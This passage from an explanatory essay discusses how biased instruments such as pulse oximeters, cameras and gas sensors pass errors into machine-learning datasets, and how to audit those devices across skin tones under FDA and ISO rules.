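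The pairs must also cover the range of values that matters. *Bias-Aware Detection Limits, Calibration Transfer and Matched-Control Robustness Assessment* simulated 30 optical sensors of the same design with small manufacturing differences. With the design's standard calibration, the temperature error was 52°C. Recalibrating each sensor at one reference point reduced the error to 3.2°C near that point but only to 16.9°C over the whole range. Oximeter pairs from patients with healthy oxygen levels could likewise leave the error at 85 per cent saturation almost unchanged.

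Engineers working with cheap gas sensors have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a network may contain hundreds of devices. They conventionally calibrate each sensor by placing a reference instrument beside it. *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2026) uses six months of paired data from five places in a university laboratory to test how far a limited number of reference readings can serve many sensors. *AI Methods in Sensor Calibration*, a review, describes transfer learning, in which a model trained on some devices needs only a little extra data from a new one. Retraining the whole model takes more data, and according to *BDSER-InceptionNet*, it can overfit a small dataset.

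Even unlabelled readings can sometimes help correct a biased measurement. In *Leakage-Free Benchmarking of Electronic Noses for Beef Freshness*, a network that judged meat by its smell scored 0.464 (1 is perfect) on data from a different device. Rescaling each device's readings to the same average and spread raised the score to 0.633, still below the network's score on data from the original collection. Like colour normalisation of tissue slides, this rescaling assumes the devices measured a similar mix of samples. If one device had measured mostly spoiled beef, rescaling would make its readings of spoiled beef look average.

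### Training on raw sensor data

Another approach is to train on data from before the step that caused the loss. A camera's raw file contains the sensor's values before white balance, tone mapping and JPEG compression. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) reports that raw data can help models detect and outline objects in difficult light. One reason is that tone mapping often removes differences in brightness, which shadow-detection work cited by *RAWild* (2026) preserved by using raw images.

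The main obstacle is that most large collections contain only finished pictures. *ReRAW* (2025) addresses this by converting finished pictures into imitation raw files. It tested three small object detectors, each trained in four ways. The detectors generally did best when trained first on a mixture of imitation and real raw files, then fine-tuned on real ones. This usually beat training and testing on finished pictures. Results were generally worse when the first stage used only finished pictures or lower-quality imitation files.

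The imitation raw files contain no more information about the scene than the JPEGs they were made from. They let a detector learn what cars and pedestrians look like in raw format, and the real raw files then supply detail that a JPEG would have lost.

Raw data can't fix a bad exposure. In the earlier example of two people in front of a pale wall, the darker face had about 10 levels of shading and about 1.5 levels of noise in the finished picture. In a raw file with 4,096 levels, the same face would have about 39 levels of shading and about 6 of noise. The shading is roughly six times the noise in both files because the sensor collected the same 240 electrons from that face. The raw file would help more if the camera's processing had smoothed away fine lines or clipped a colour, but it would still lack anything the sensor itself clipped.

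*MERIT* (2026) proposes one network that translates raw pictures from any of several cameras into the format of another, so that a detector doesn't have to be retrained for each camera's raw format. Many detectors said to work on raw data still depend on an image signal processor, according to *ILLRAW* (2026). *RawVLA* (2026) trains a new processing network for each robot control model. Its simulated tests used approximate raw data that lacks much of the variety of real sensors. None of these studies measured whether raw data narrows gaps between skin tones.

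### When the faulty instrument supplies the labels

Fine-tuning assumes that the labels in the new data are more accurate than the model. If they come from the faulty instrument, training makes the model worse while its test results improve. Consider a model that correctly estimates a dark-skinned patient's oxygen saturation as 87 per cent. A hospital fine-tunes it on oximeter readings, which are 1.5 points too high for such patients, so the label is 88.5. If each round of training closes a fifth of the gap between the estimate and the label, the estimates are as follows:

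| Rounds of training | Estimate | Error according to the oximeter | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 87.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 88.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 88.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Leaving skin colour out of the model's inputs wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because vital signs can partly reveal a patient's race, as Velichkovska and colleagues found.

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly with oximeter labels, but the conditions for it exist. *Camera Measurement of Blood Oxygen Saturation* (2025) describes networks that learn to estimate SpO2 from video of the skin. If the training values come from a fingertip oximeter, the network's estimates can reproduce the oximeter's offset, in addition to the camera's own problems with dark skin.

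Adding a few accurate labels to many faulty ones is not enough. With 900 faulty labels of 88.5 and 100 accurate labels of 87 for patients like this one, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 88.35. Training first on the plentiful data and then on the accurate labels alone works better. *Veli* (2025) describes a similar approach in CaliFormer, an air-quality model that first learns to reconstruct the readings of cheap sensors without labels, and then learns to correct them from reference stations. *Veli* notes that such methods assume the reference instruments are accurate and well maintained.

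Shortcuts are a different case because the problem is information that the file shouldn't contain. The data processing inequality allows later processing to remove information, so altered training pictures or an adversarial layer can weaken camera traces, though they may also weaken useful detail. The table lists what each kind of error requires.

| Kind of error | What is needed to correct it | What remains |
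|---|---|---|
| Known brightness or loudness curve | The formula, or metadata that identifies it | Losses from rounding and compression |
| Same offset for everyone | Paired readings across the whole range of values | Random scatter |
| Offset that depends on pigment | Paired readings, plus each person's pigment and preferably the raw signal | Scatter, and errors in measuring pigment |
| Random scatter | Repeated independent readings, or a better instrument | Errors that recur in every reading of the same person |
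| Clipped or filtered detail | A new recording, or a second measurement of the same scene | In old files, only a guess at what is typical |
| Detail lost in a camera's processing | The raw file | Noise, and anything the sensor clipped |
| Traces of the instrument that act as a shortcut | Training data in which settings and subjects are unrelated, or methods that remove the traces | Weaker traces, and sometimes a loss of useful detail |
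| Labels from a faulty instrument | New labels from a better instrument | Errors in cases that nobody can measure again |

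## How to audit the instruments behind a dataset

An instrument audit identifies the devices that produced a dataset and measures their errors for the people and conditions the model will meet. Most fairness audits look only at the model. ICCN (2026), a newsletter for intensive care staff, points out that a hospital can compare a model's accuracy between racial groups, find no difference and still miss a fault in its oximeters, because the same oximeters supplied the data for the comparison. An audit that could catch such a fault has six steps:

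1. List the device, firmware and settings behind each field in the dataset.
2. Find out whom or what the manufacturer calibrated each device on.
3. Test each device against a better reference, across the people and conditions of use.
4. Report bias, scatter and missed cases for each group.
5. Give the same model readings from a better instrument and count how many of its outputs change.
6. Repeat the tests when a device, its firmware or its settings change.

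Pulse oximeters are the best precedent, because regulators already expect their manufacturers to do much of the third step.

### From a column of numbers to a device

A column labelled "SpO2" can mix readings from several brands of oximeter and several versions of their firmware. For each reading, the auditor needs the manufacturer, model, sensor, firmware version, averaging time and date. For pictures, the list should include the exposure mode, white balance, file format and any later resizing, and for sound, the microphone, sampling rate, codec and noise suppression. The list should also include accessories. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the current international standard for pulse oximeters, requires manufacturers to include them in their tests on people.

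Hospitals rarely keep this information in one place. According to ICCN, most have nobody who could name both the oximeters on the wards and the algorithms that use their readings. An auditor may have to match purchasing records with the IT department's list of algorithms.

An auditor can use the list to find a problem before any testing. If intensive care uses one brand and the general wards use another that reads a point higher, a model may treat part of the difference between the brands as a difference between the patients. The auditor can check for this by counting how often each device appears with each ward, diagnosis and skin tone.

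Next, the auditor should ask the manufacturer how many people it calibrated the device on, what skin tones they had and how low their blood oxygen fell. The auditor should also ask whether the same people took part in the accuracy test. In its draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends keeping the two groups separate, for the same reason that developers keep test data apart from training data.

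Some independent test results are public. *Open Access Dataset and Common Data Model for Pulse Oximeter Performance Data* describes a shared collection of oximeter tests that also records volunteers' skin colour and finger size. Such data are useful because manufacturers' claims aren't always accurate. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, some results contradicted them, and five of the 11 devices had a root mean square error (A_rms) above the FDA's limit of 3 per cent.

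### The approval rules for oximeters

Manufacturers test an oximeter's accuracy in much the same way as they calibrate it, on healthy volunteers. The older rules limit only the overall error, while the FDA's draft of January 2025 also limits differences between skin tones:

| Rule | Minimum number of volunteers | Limit on A_rms | Limit on the difference in average error between skin-tone groups |
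|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, 2013 | 10, including two people or 15% with dark skin | 3% | None |
| ISO standard, 2017 | 10, including two with dark skin | 4% | None |
| FDA draft, 2025 | 150, with at least a quarter in each of three groups | Under 3% | Under 3.5 points at an SaO2 of 70 to 85%, and under 1.5 points above 85% |

The draft's three groups are shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10 on the Monk Skin Tone scale, judged on the forehead. At least half of the darkest group should also have an individual typology angle (ITA) of −50° or lower. The FDA recommends at least 3,000 pairs of readings, with 20 or more per person, spread over saturations from 70 to 100 per cent. It applies the same limits of 3.5 and 1.5 points to the change in average error over 100° of ITA. The manufacturer measures ITA where the sensor touches the skin.

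To show that a device meets these limits, its manufacturer has to show that the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies within them. The FDA also wants the analysis to include every volunteer and every attempted reading, even failed ones. If an oximeter often gives no reading on dark skin, leaving out the failures would make it look better than it is.

The draft has no legal force, and the 2013 guidance stays in place until the FDA finalises the new one. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finalising the draft was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. The draft mainly concerns new devices, but according to Healthcare Dive, the FDA also recommended that manufacturers check whether oximeters already on the market perform equally well across skin tones, and it plans to publish a list of those labelled as doing so.

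ISO moved faster, replacing its 2017 standard with a new edition in April 2026. The new edition lowers the limit on A_rms, requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones, and makes manufacturers measure how the average error changes with pigment. A 2025 draft set the minimum at 24 volunteers, including six from each end of the Monk scale, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*.

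Even the FDA's stricter limits allow a considerable gap in missed cases between skin tones. In the earlier A_rms example, an offset of 1.5 points raised the share of missed low readings from 2.3 to 8.1 per cent, and a device with an offset of 1.4 points would be within the limit. The NHS study of five home oximeters by Martin and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. It found average shifts of 0.6 to 1.5 points between skin tones 90° apart, or about 0.7 to 1.7 points per 100°, so at least one of the five would have been well under 1.5. Yet all five missed at least 2.3 times as many cases of low saturation on dark skin as on light skin. The comparison is rough because these were very ill patients, not healthy volunteers. Still, an audit should count missed cases directly instead of inferring them from the average error.

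### Thirty-four oximeters under four sets of rules

Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults, at least a quarter of them with dark skin. They then applied both the existing rules and the ones they expected ISO and the FDA to adopt. With 24 volunteers per device, the results were:

| Rules | Devices that passed (of 34) |
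|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 | 28 |
| FDA, 2013 | 22 |
| ISO, anticipated | 21 |
| FDA, anticipated | 1 |

Eleven of the 34 oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light skin across the whole range from 70 to 100 per cent oxygen saturation. ICCN reports a median difference of 1.42 points for these eleven. The other devices showed no such consistent pattern, so a hospital could reduce the problem by choosing its oximeters carefully.

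The researchers also simulated the test with different selections of volunteers and found that 18 of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who was selected. An auditor who reads that a device "meets the standard" should therefore ask how many people took part and how wide the confidence intervals were.

A small test can fail a good device because it leaves too much uncertainty about the difference between groups, so the low pass rate under the anticipated FDA rules doesn't mean that 33 of the devices are unsafe. More devices passed with larger groups, and the FDA's draft recommends 150 people, over six times as many as in the main analysis.

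### How many people and cases an audit needs

Suppose an oximeter's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented but plausible figure). With six people in each of two groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 1.7 points either side of the estimate. Even a device that showed no difference would fail a limit of 1.5 points, because the interval would extend beyond it.

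The number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of passing is

n = 2 × 1.5² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (1.5 − D)²

where *D* is the true difference between the groups, 1.96 comes from the 95 per cent interval and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. If *D* is 0, the test needs 16 people per group. If *D* is 0.5, it needs 36, which is close to the minimum of 38 per group in the FDA's draft. If *D* is 1, it needs 141.

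Comparing missed cases takes more data than comparing averages. To tell a miss rate *p* of 2.3 per cent from a miss rate *q* of 8.1 per cent, with the same 80 per cent chance of success, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

or about 225 independent cases. Detecting the 1.5-point offset behind those two rates would take only about 44 readings per group, if the scatter is 2.5 points. This is one reason to report the average error as well, although it can't replace the count of missed cases.

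All 225 cases must have true values in the danger range, because a patient with a healthy saturation can't be a missed case. If such cases were as rare as in the NHS study (95 of 5,656 blood samples), an auditor would need about 13,400 samples per group to find 225.

Laboratory tests can lower the volunteers' oxygen deliberately, but repeated readings from one person aren't independent. If the correlation between them is 0.5, then 20 readings carry as much information as

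20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9

independent ones. Collecting the equivalent of 225 cases would take about 118 people per group, each with 20 readings near the danger level. Most hospitals can't do that alone, but several could pool their paired readings, provided that they recorded the device and the skin tone in the same way.

### Measuring skin tone for the audit

Misclassifying people's skin tone can make an instrument's error look smaller, just as averaging by race can. If a third of the people in the "dark" group actually have medium skin, on which the oximeter is accurate, an offset of 2 points on dark skin appears as a group average of 1.3, which is within the FDA's limit.

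Researchers made this kind of mistake in the test of 11 fingertip oximeters. Judging by eye on the Fitzpatrick scale, they often classed people as dark-skinned whose ITA values were not in the dark range. The FDA prefers the Monk scale, partly because different people using it tend to agree. But they need to see the same colours to agree, and Philips points out that printed Monk charts vary. *Challenges of Subjective Skin Color Scales* (Verkruysse, Jaffe and colleagues, 2024) argues for using instruments instead. Two of the letter's four signatories worked for Philips, although one of the others, Michael Lipnick, took part in the 34-device comparison.

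ITA is more repeatable. Martin and colleagues took four readings from each patient's hand, and the typical standard error was 3°, small compared with the 90° between their typical light and dark skin. But ITA isn't a pure measure of melanin. Skin with a lightness *L* of 35 and a yellowness *b* of 10 has an ITA of −56°, while skin with an *L* of 30 and a *b* of 15 has −53°. The first counts as darker by ITA, although its lightness is higher.

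The measurement site also matters, because a forehead may be more tanned than a finger. Weir and colleagues recommend taking three readings with an instrument, or using at least two raters with a visual scale. They advise against pressing on the skin, because pressure drives out blood and changes the skin's colour. They also suggest lighting with a colour temperature of 5,000 to 6,500 K, similar to daylight.

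Measuring skin tone from photographs is much less reliable. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. Exposure alone can have a large effect on ITA. For example, skin with an *L* of 50 and a *b* of 15 has an ITA of 0°. If the camera collects half as much light and nothing corrects for it, *L* falls to about 36, *b* to about 12, and ITA to −49°. With twice the light, ITA rises to 42°. The same person's skin can therefore measure close to either the typical dark skin (−44°) or the typical light skin (46°) in the NHS study.

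Auditors who sort people by how dark their skin looks in the photographs being tested may be sorting them by exposure. If a face recognition system failed on 10 per cent of under-exposed pictures and 2 per cent of well-exposed ones, whatever the person's skin tone, auditors who sorted the pictures by brightness would report a large skin-tone gap that doesn't exist. Balestrio corrects the white balance using the background and measures only the skin areas of the face. This helps with the colour of the light, but it can't establish how bright the skin should have been. The auditor needs an object of known reflectance in the picture, or a separate measurement of the person's skin, to establish that.

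### Testing, swapping and repeating

An audit can start with charts and test tones, which are inexpensive. For a camera, the auditor can photograph a chart of light and dark patches at several light levels and note where neighbouring patches become indistinguishable. For a microphone, the auditor can play tones from 100 to 8,000 Hz at equal volume and measure the level of each in the recording. These tests reveal clipping, missing frequencies and, if repeated, changes over time.

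Oximeter engineers use a device called a functional tester to imitate the signal from a finger, but it can't replace tests on people. The FDA considers it useful for checking pulse rate and alarms but unsuitable for judging SpO2 accuracy, because it may not reproduce everything about living tissue that affects a reading.

Instruments should be tested on people and in conditions similar to those in which the model will work. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary of the San Francisco study of intensive care patients, oximeters performed worse than the regulatory standard requires. Their readings were too low on average, but 20 per cent were too high, and that share differed between pigment groups. An auditor who looked only at the average would have concluded that the devices erred on the safe side.

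Tests should also reach the lowest values that matter. In *Performance of Wearable Pulse Oximetry During Controlled Hypoxia Induction*, the A_rms of an Apple Watch Series 7 rose from 2.27 to 7.26 per cent as saturation fell from 100 to 60 per cent. The reference needs checking too, because even laboratory instruments can disagree. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, published a comparison of two manufacturers' co-oximeters, which measure SaO2 in blood.

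For each group, the report should give the number of people and of cases in the danger range, the average error and scatter, and the missed cases, false alarms and failed readings. Manufacturers have begun to publish some of this. HospiMedica's *Reusable Pulse Oximetry Sensor Improves Accuracy Across Skin Tones* reports that the new Philips clip's accuracy differed by less than 0.5 per cent between light and dark skin at saturations from 85 to 100 per cent. That is more informative than the overall A_rms of 1.6 per cent, but it comes from the company's own tests and leaves out missed cases and saturations below 85 per cent.

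The fifth step adapts the two-model experiment to a finished model by rerunning the model with SaO2 in place of SpO2. The auditor should count both the alerts that are added and those that are removed. If the better readings add 16 alerts and remove 10, the total rises by only six, but 26 patients get a different result. Some of the new results may be wrong, since a model trained on SpO2 may have learned to correct for the oximeter's average offset.

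For a camera or a telephone line, the equivalent is to record the same people with the old equipment and with better equipment, then run the model on both sets of recordings.

A rule makes it easier to decide when to repeat an audit. The FDA's draft lists changes to an oximeter that would probably require a new clearance, including significant changes to the sensor, the SpO2 algorithm or the algorithm's inputs. If a change doesn't affect the optics, signal processing or algorithm, the manufacturer may not need new tests on people. Developers could use a similar rule for a phone's camera, where a software update can alter the exposure or noise reduction without a hardware change. They can run saved raw files through the new software and compare the results, but a new sensor or lens requires new recordings.

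### When the metadata is gone

Developers who collect pictures or sound from the web usually can't list the devices that recorded them, because few of the files still have their metadata. An auditor can still find some evidence in the files by counting clipped pixels, reading the compression settings from a JPEG, and looking for the empty band above 4,000 Hz that telephone lines and low sampling rates leave.

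A classifier can also predict the type of camera, as in the metadata tests on image encoders. Its predictions are too uncertain to identify the camera behind a single picture, but they may show that one category contains far more phone pictures than another. The auditor needs pictures from known cameras to test the classifier.

The auditor can also degrade good pictures or sound from known equipment, by lowering the exposure, adding noise or applying a telephone codec, and measure how the model's errors change for each group. This shows how sensitive the model is to each fault, but not how common the fault was in the training data. The most useful step is probably to build a small new test set with known devices, a colour chart in each picture and measured skin tones. The auditor can use it to check whether the finished model works, although it can't repair the old data.

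### Documentation and the EU AI Act

The best-known template for describing a dataset is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. Its questions cover the hardware or sensors that collected the data and how the dataset's creators validated them, which qualifies ICCN's claim that fairness tools ignore the sensor. But "bedside pulse oximeters, approved for medical use" would count as an answer, even though it gives almost no information about the error on dark skin. A useful answer would name the oximeter models and firmware, describe the people in the accuracy test, and give the results by group.

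Many developers leave out even simpler facts. Weir and colleagues cite a review in which only 7 of 70 deep-learning algorithms came with any information about skin tone.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data behind systems the law classes as high-risk. Developers will have to document how they collected the data and where it came from, and state their assumptions about what it is supposed to measure. They must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The datasets must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

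Article 10 doesn't mention sensors, calibration or firmware. A developer who knows that an oximeter reads too high on dark skin would still find it hard to justify leaving out this bias. It is less clear how far a developer has to search for an unknown offset. A dataset can include the right proportion of every group and still contain faulty readings for one of them, so checking representation alone wouldn't find the fault. Paired measurements would, but Article 10 doesn't specifically require them.

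Instrument labels could make auditing easier. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that the American Medical Association wants oximeter labels to warn of known errors on particular skin tones. The association complained that the FDA's draft asks manufacturers to state whether they tested a device across skin tones, but not to disclose the tones on which it performed worse.

### Objections from manufacturers

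Two industry groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), called the FDA's figure of 150 volunteers arbitrary. They argued that testing laboratories may not have the capacity for such large studies, and that this could cause a shortage of oximeters, especially for newborns. MDMA also said the FDA had based the figure on data from a borderline device.

The sample-size example partly supports MDMA, since no single number suits every device. But a test with only six or eight people per group would usually fail to show that a device performs equally across groups, even if it does. As a compromise, the FDA's draft lets manufacturers adjust the number of volunteers as results come in. Manufacturers can also test similar sensors as a group instead of one by one.

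Recruitment is another difficulty. MDMA objected that sorting volunteers by both the Monk scale and ITA would make it harder to find enough people. That is probably true, since few people may meet the strictest requirement, an ITA of −50° or lower. But the older tests provide the least evidence about these people. Laboratories could spread the cost by sharing a register of volunteers whose skin they have already measured.

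Medtronic and both industry groups wanted the FDA to follow the ISO standard so that companies wouldn't have to run two tests. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show which test is better, and the 34-device comparison suggests the choice matters a great deal. AdvaMed also warned that strict rules could lead manufacturers to sell home oximeters as wellness products, without FDA review. An auditor should therefore record whether each device had medical clearance.

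Researchers outside industry have also raised concerns. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Lipnick and other researchers called the draft a great step forward but warned that it could cause unintended harm unless the FDA refined it. Hughes and colleagues also concluded that both sets of anticipated rules needed improvement in the number of volunteers and the limits on group differences.

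An auditor can measure a device's errors without knowing its conversion formula, because a paired test needs only the reading and the blood sample. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep these formulas private, though Tobin and Jubran have called on them to disclose their algorithms. For an audit, the manufacturer would have to share only the firmware version and its test results by group. Neither would let a competitor copy the device. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to correcting old readings, which would require the formula or the original signals.
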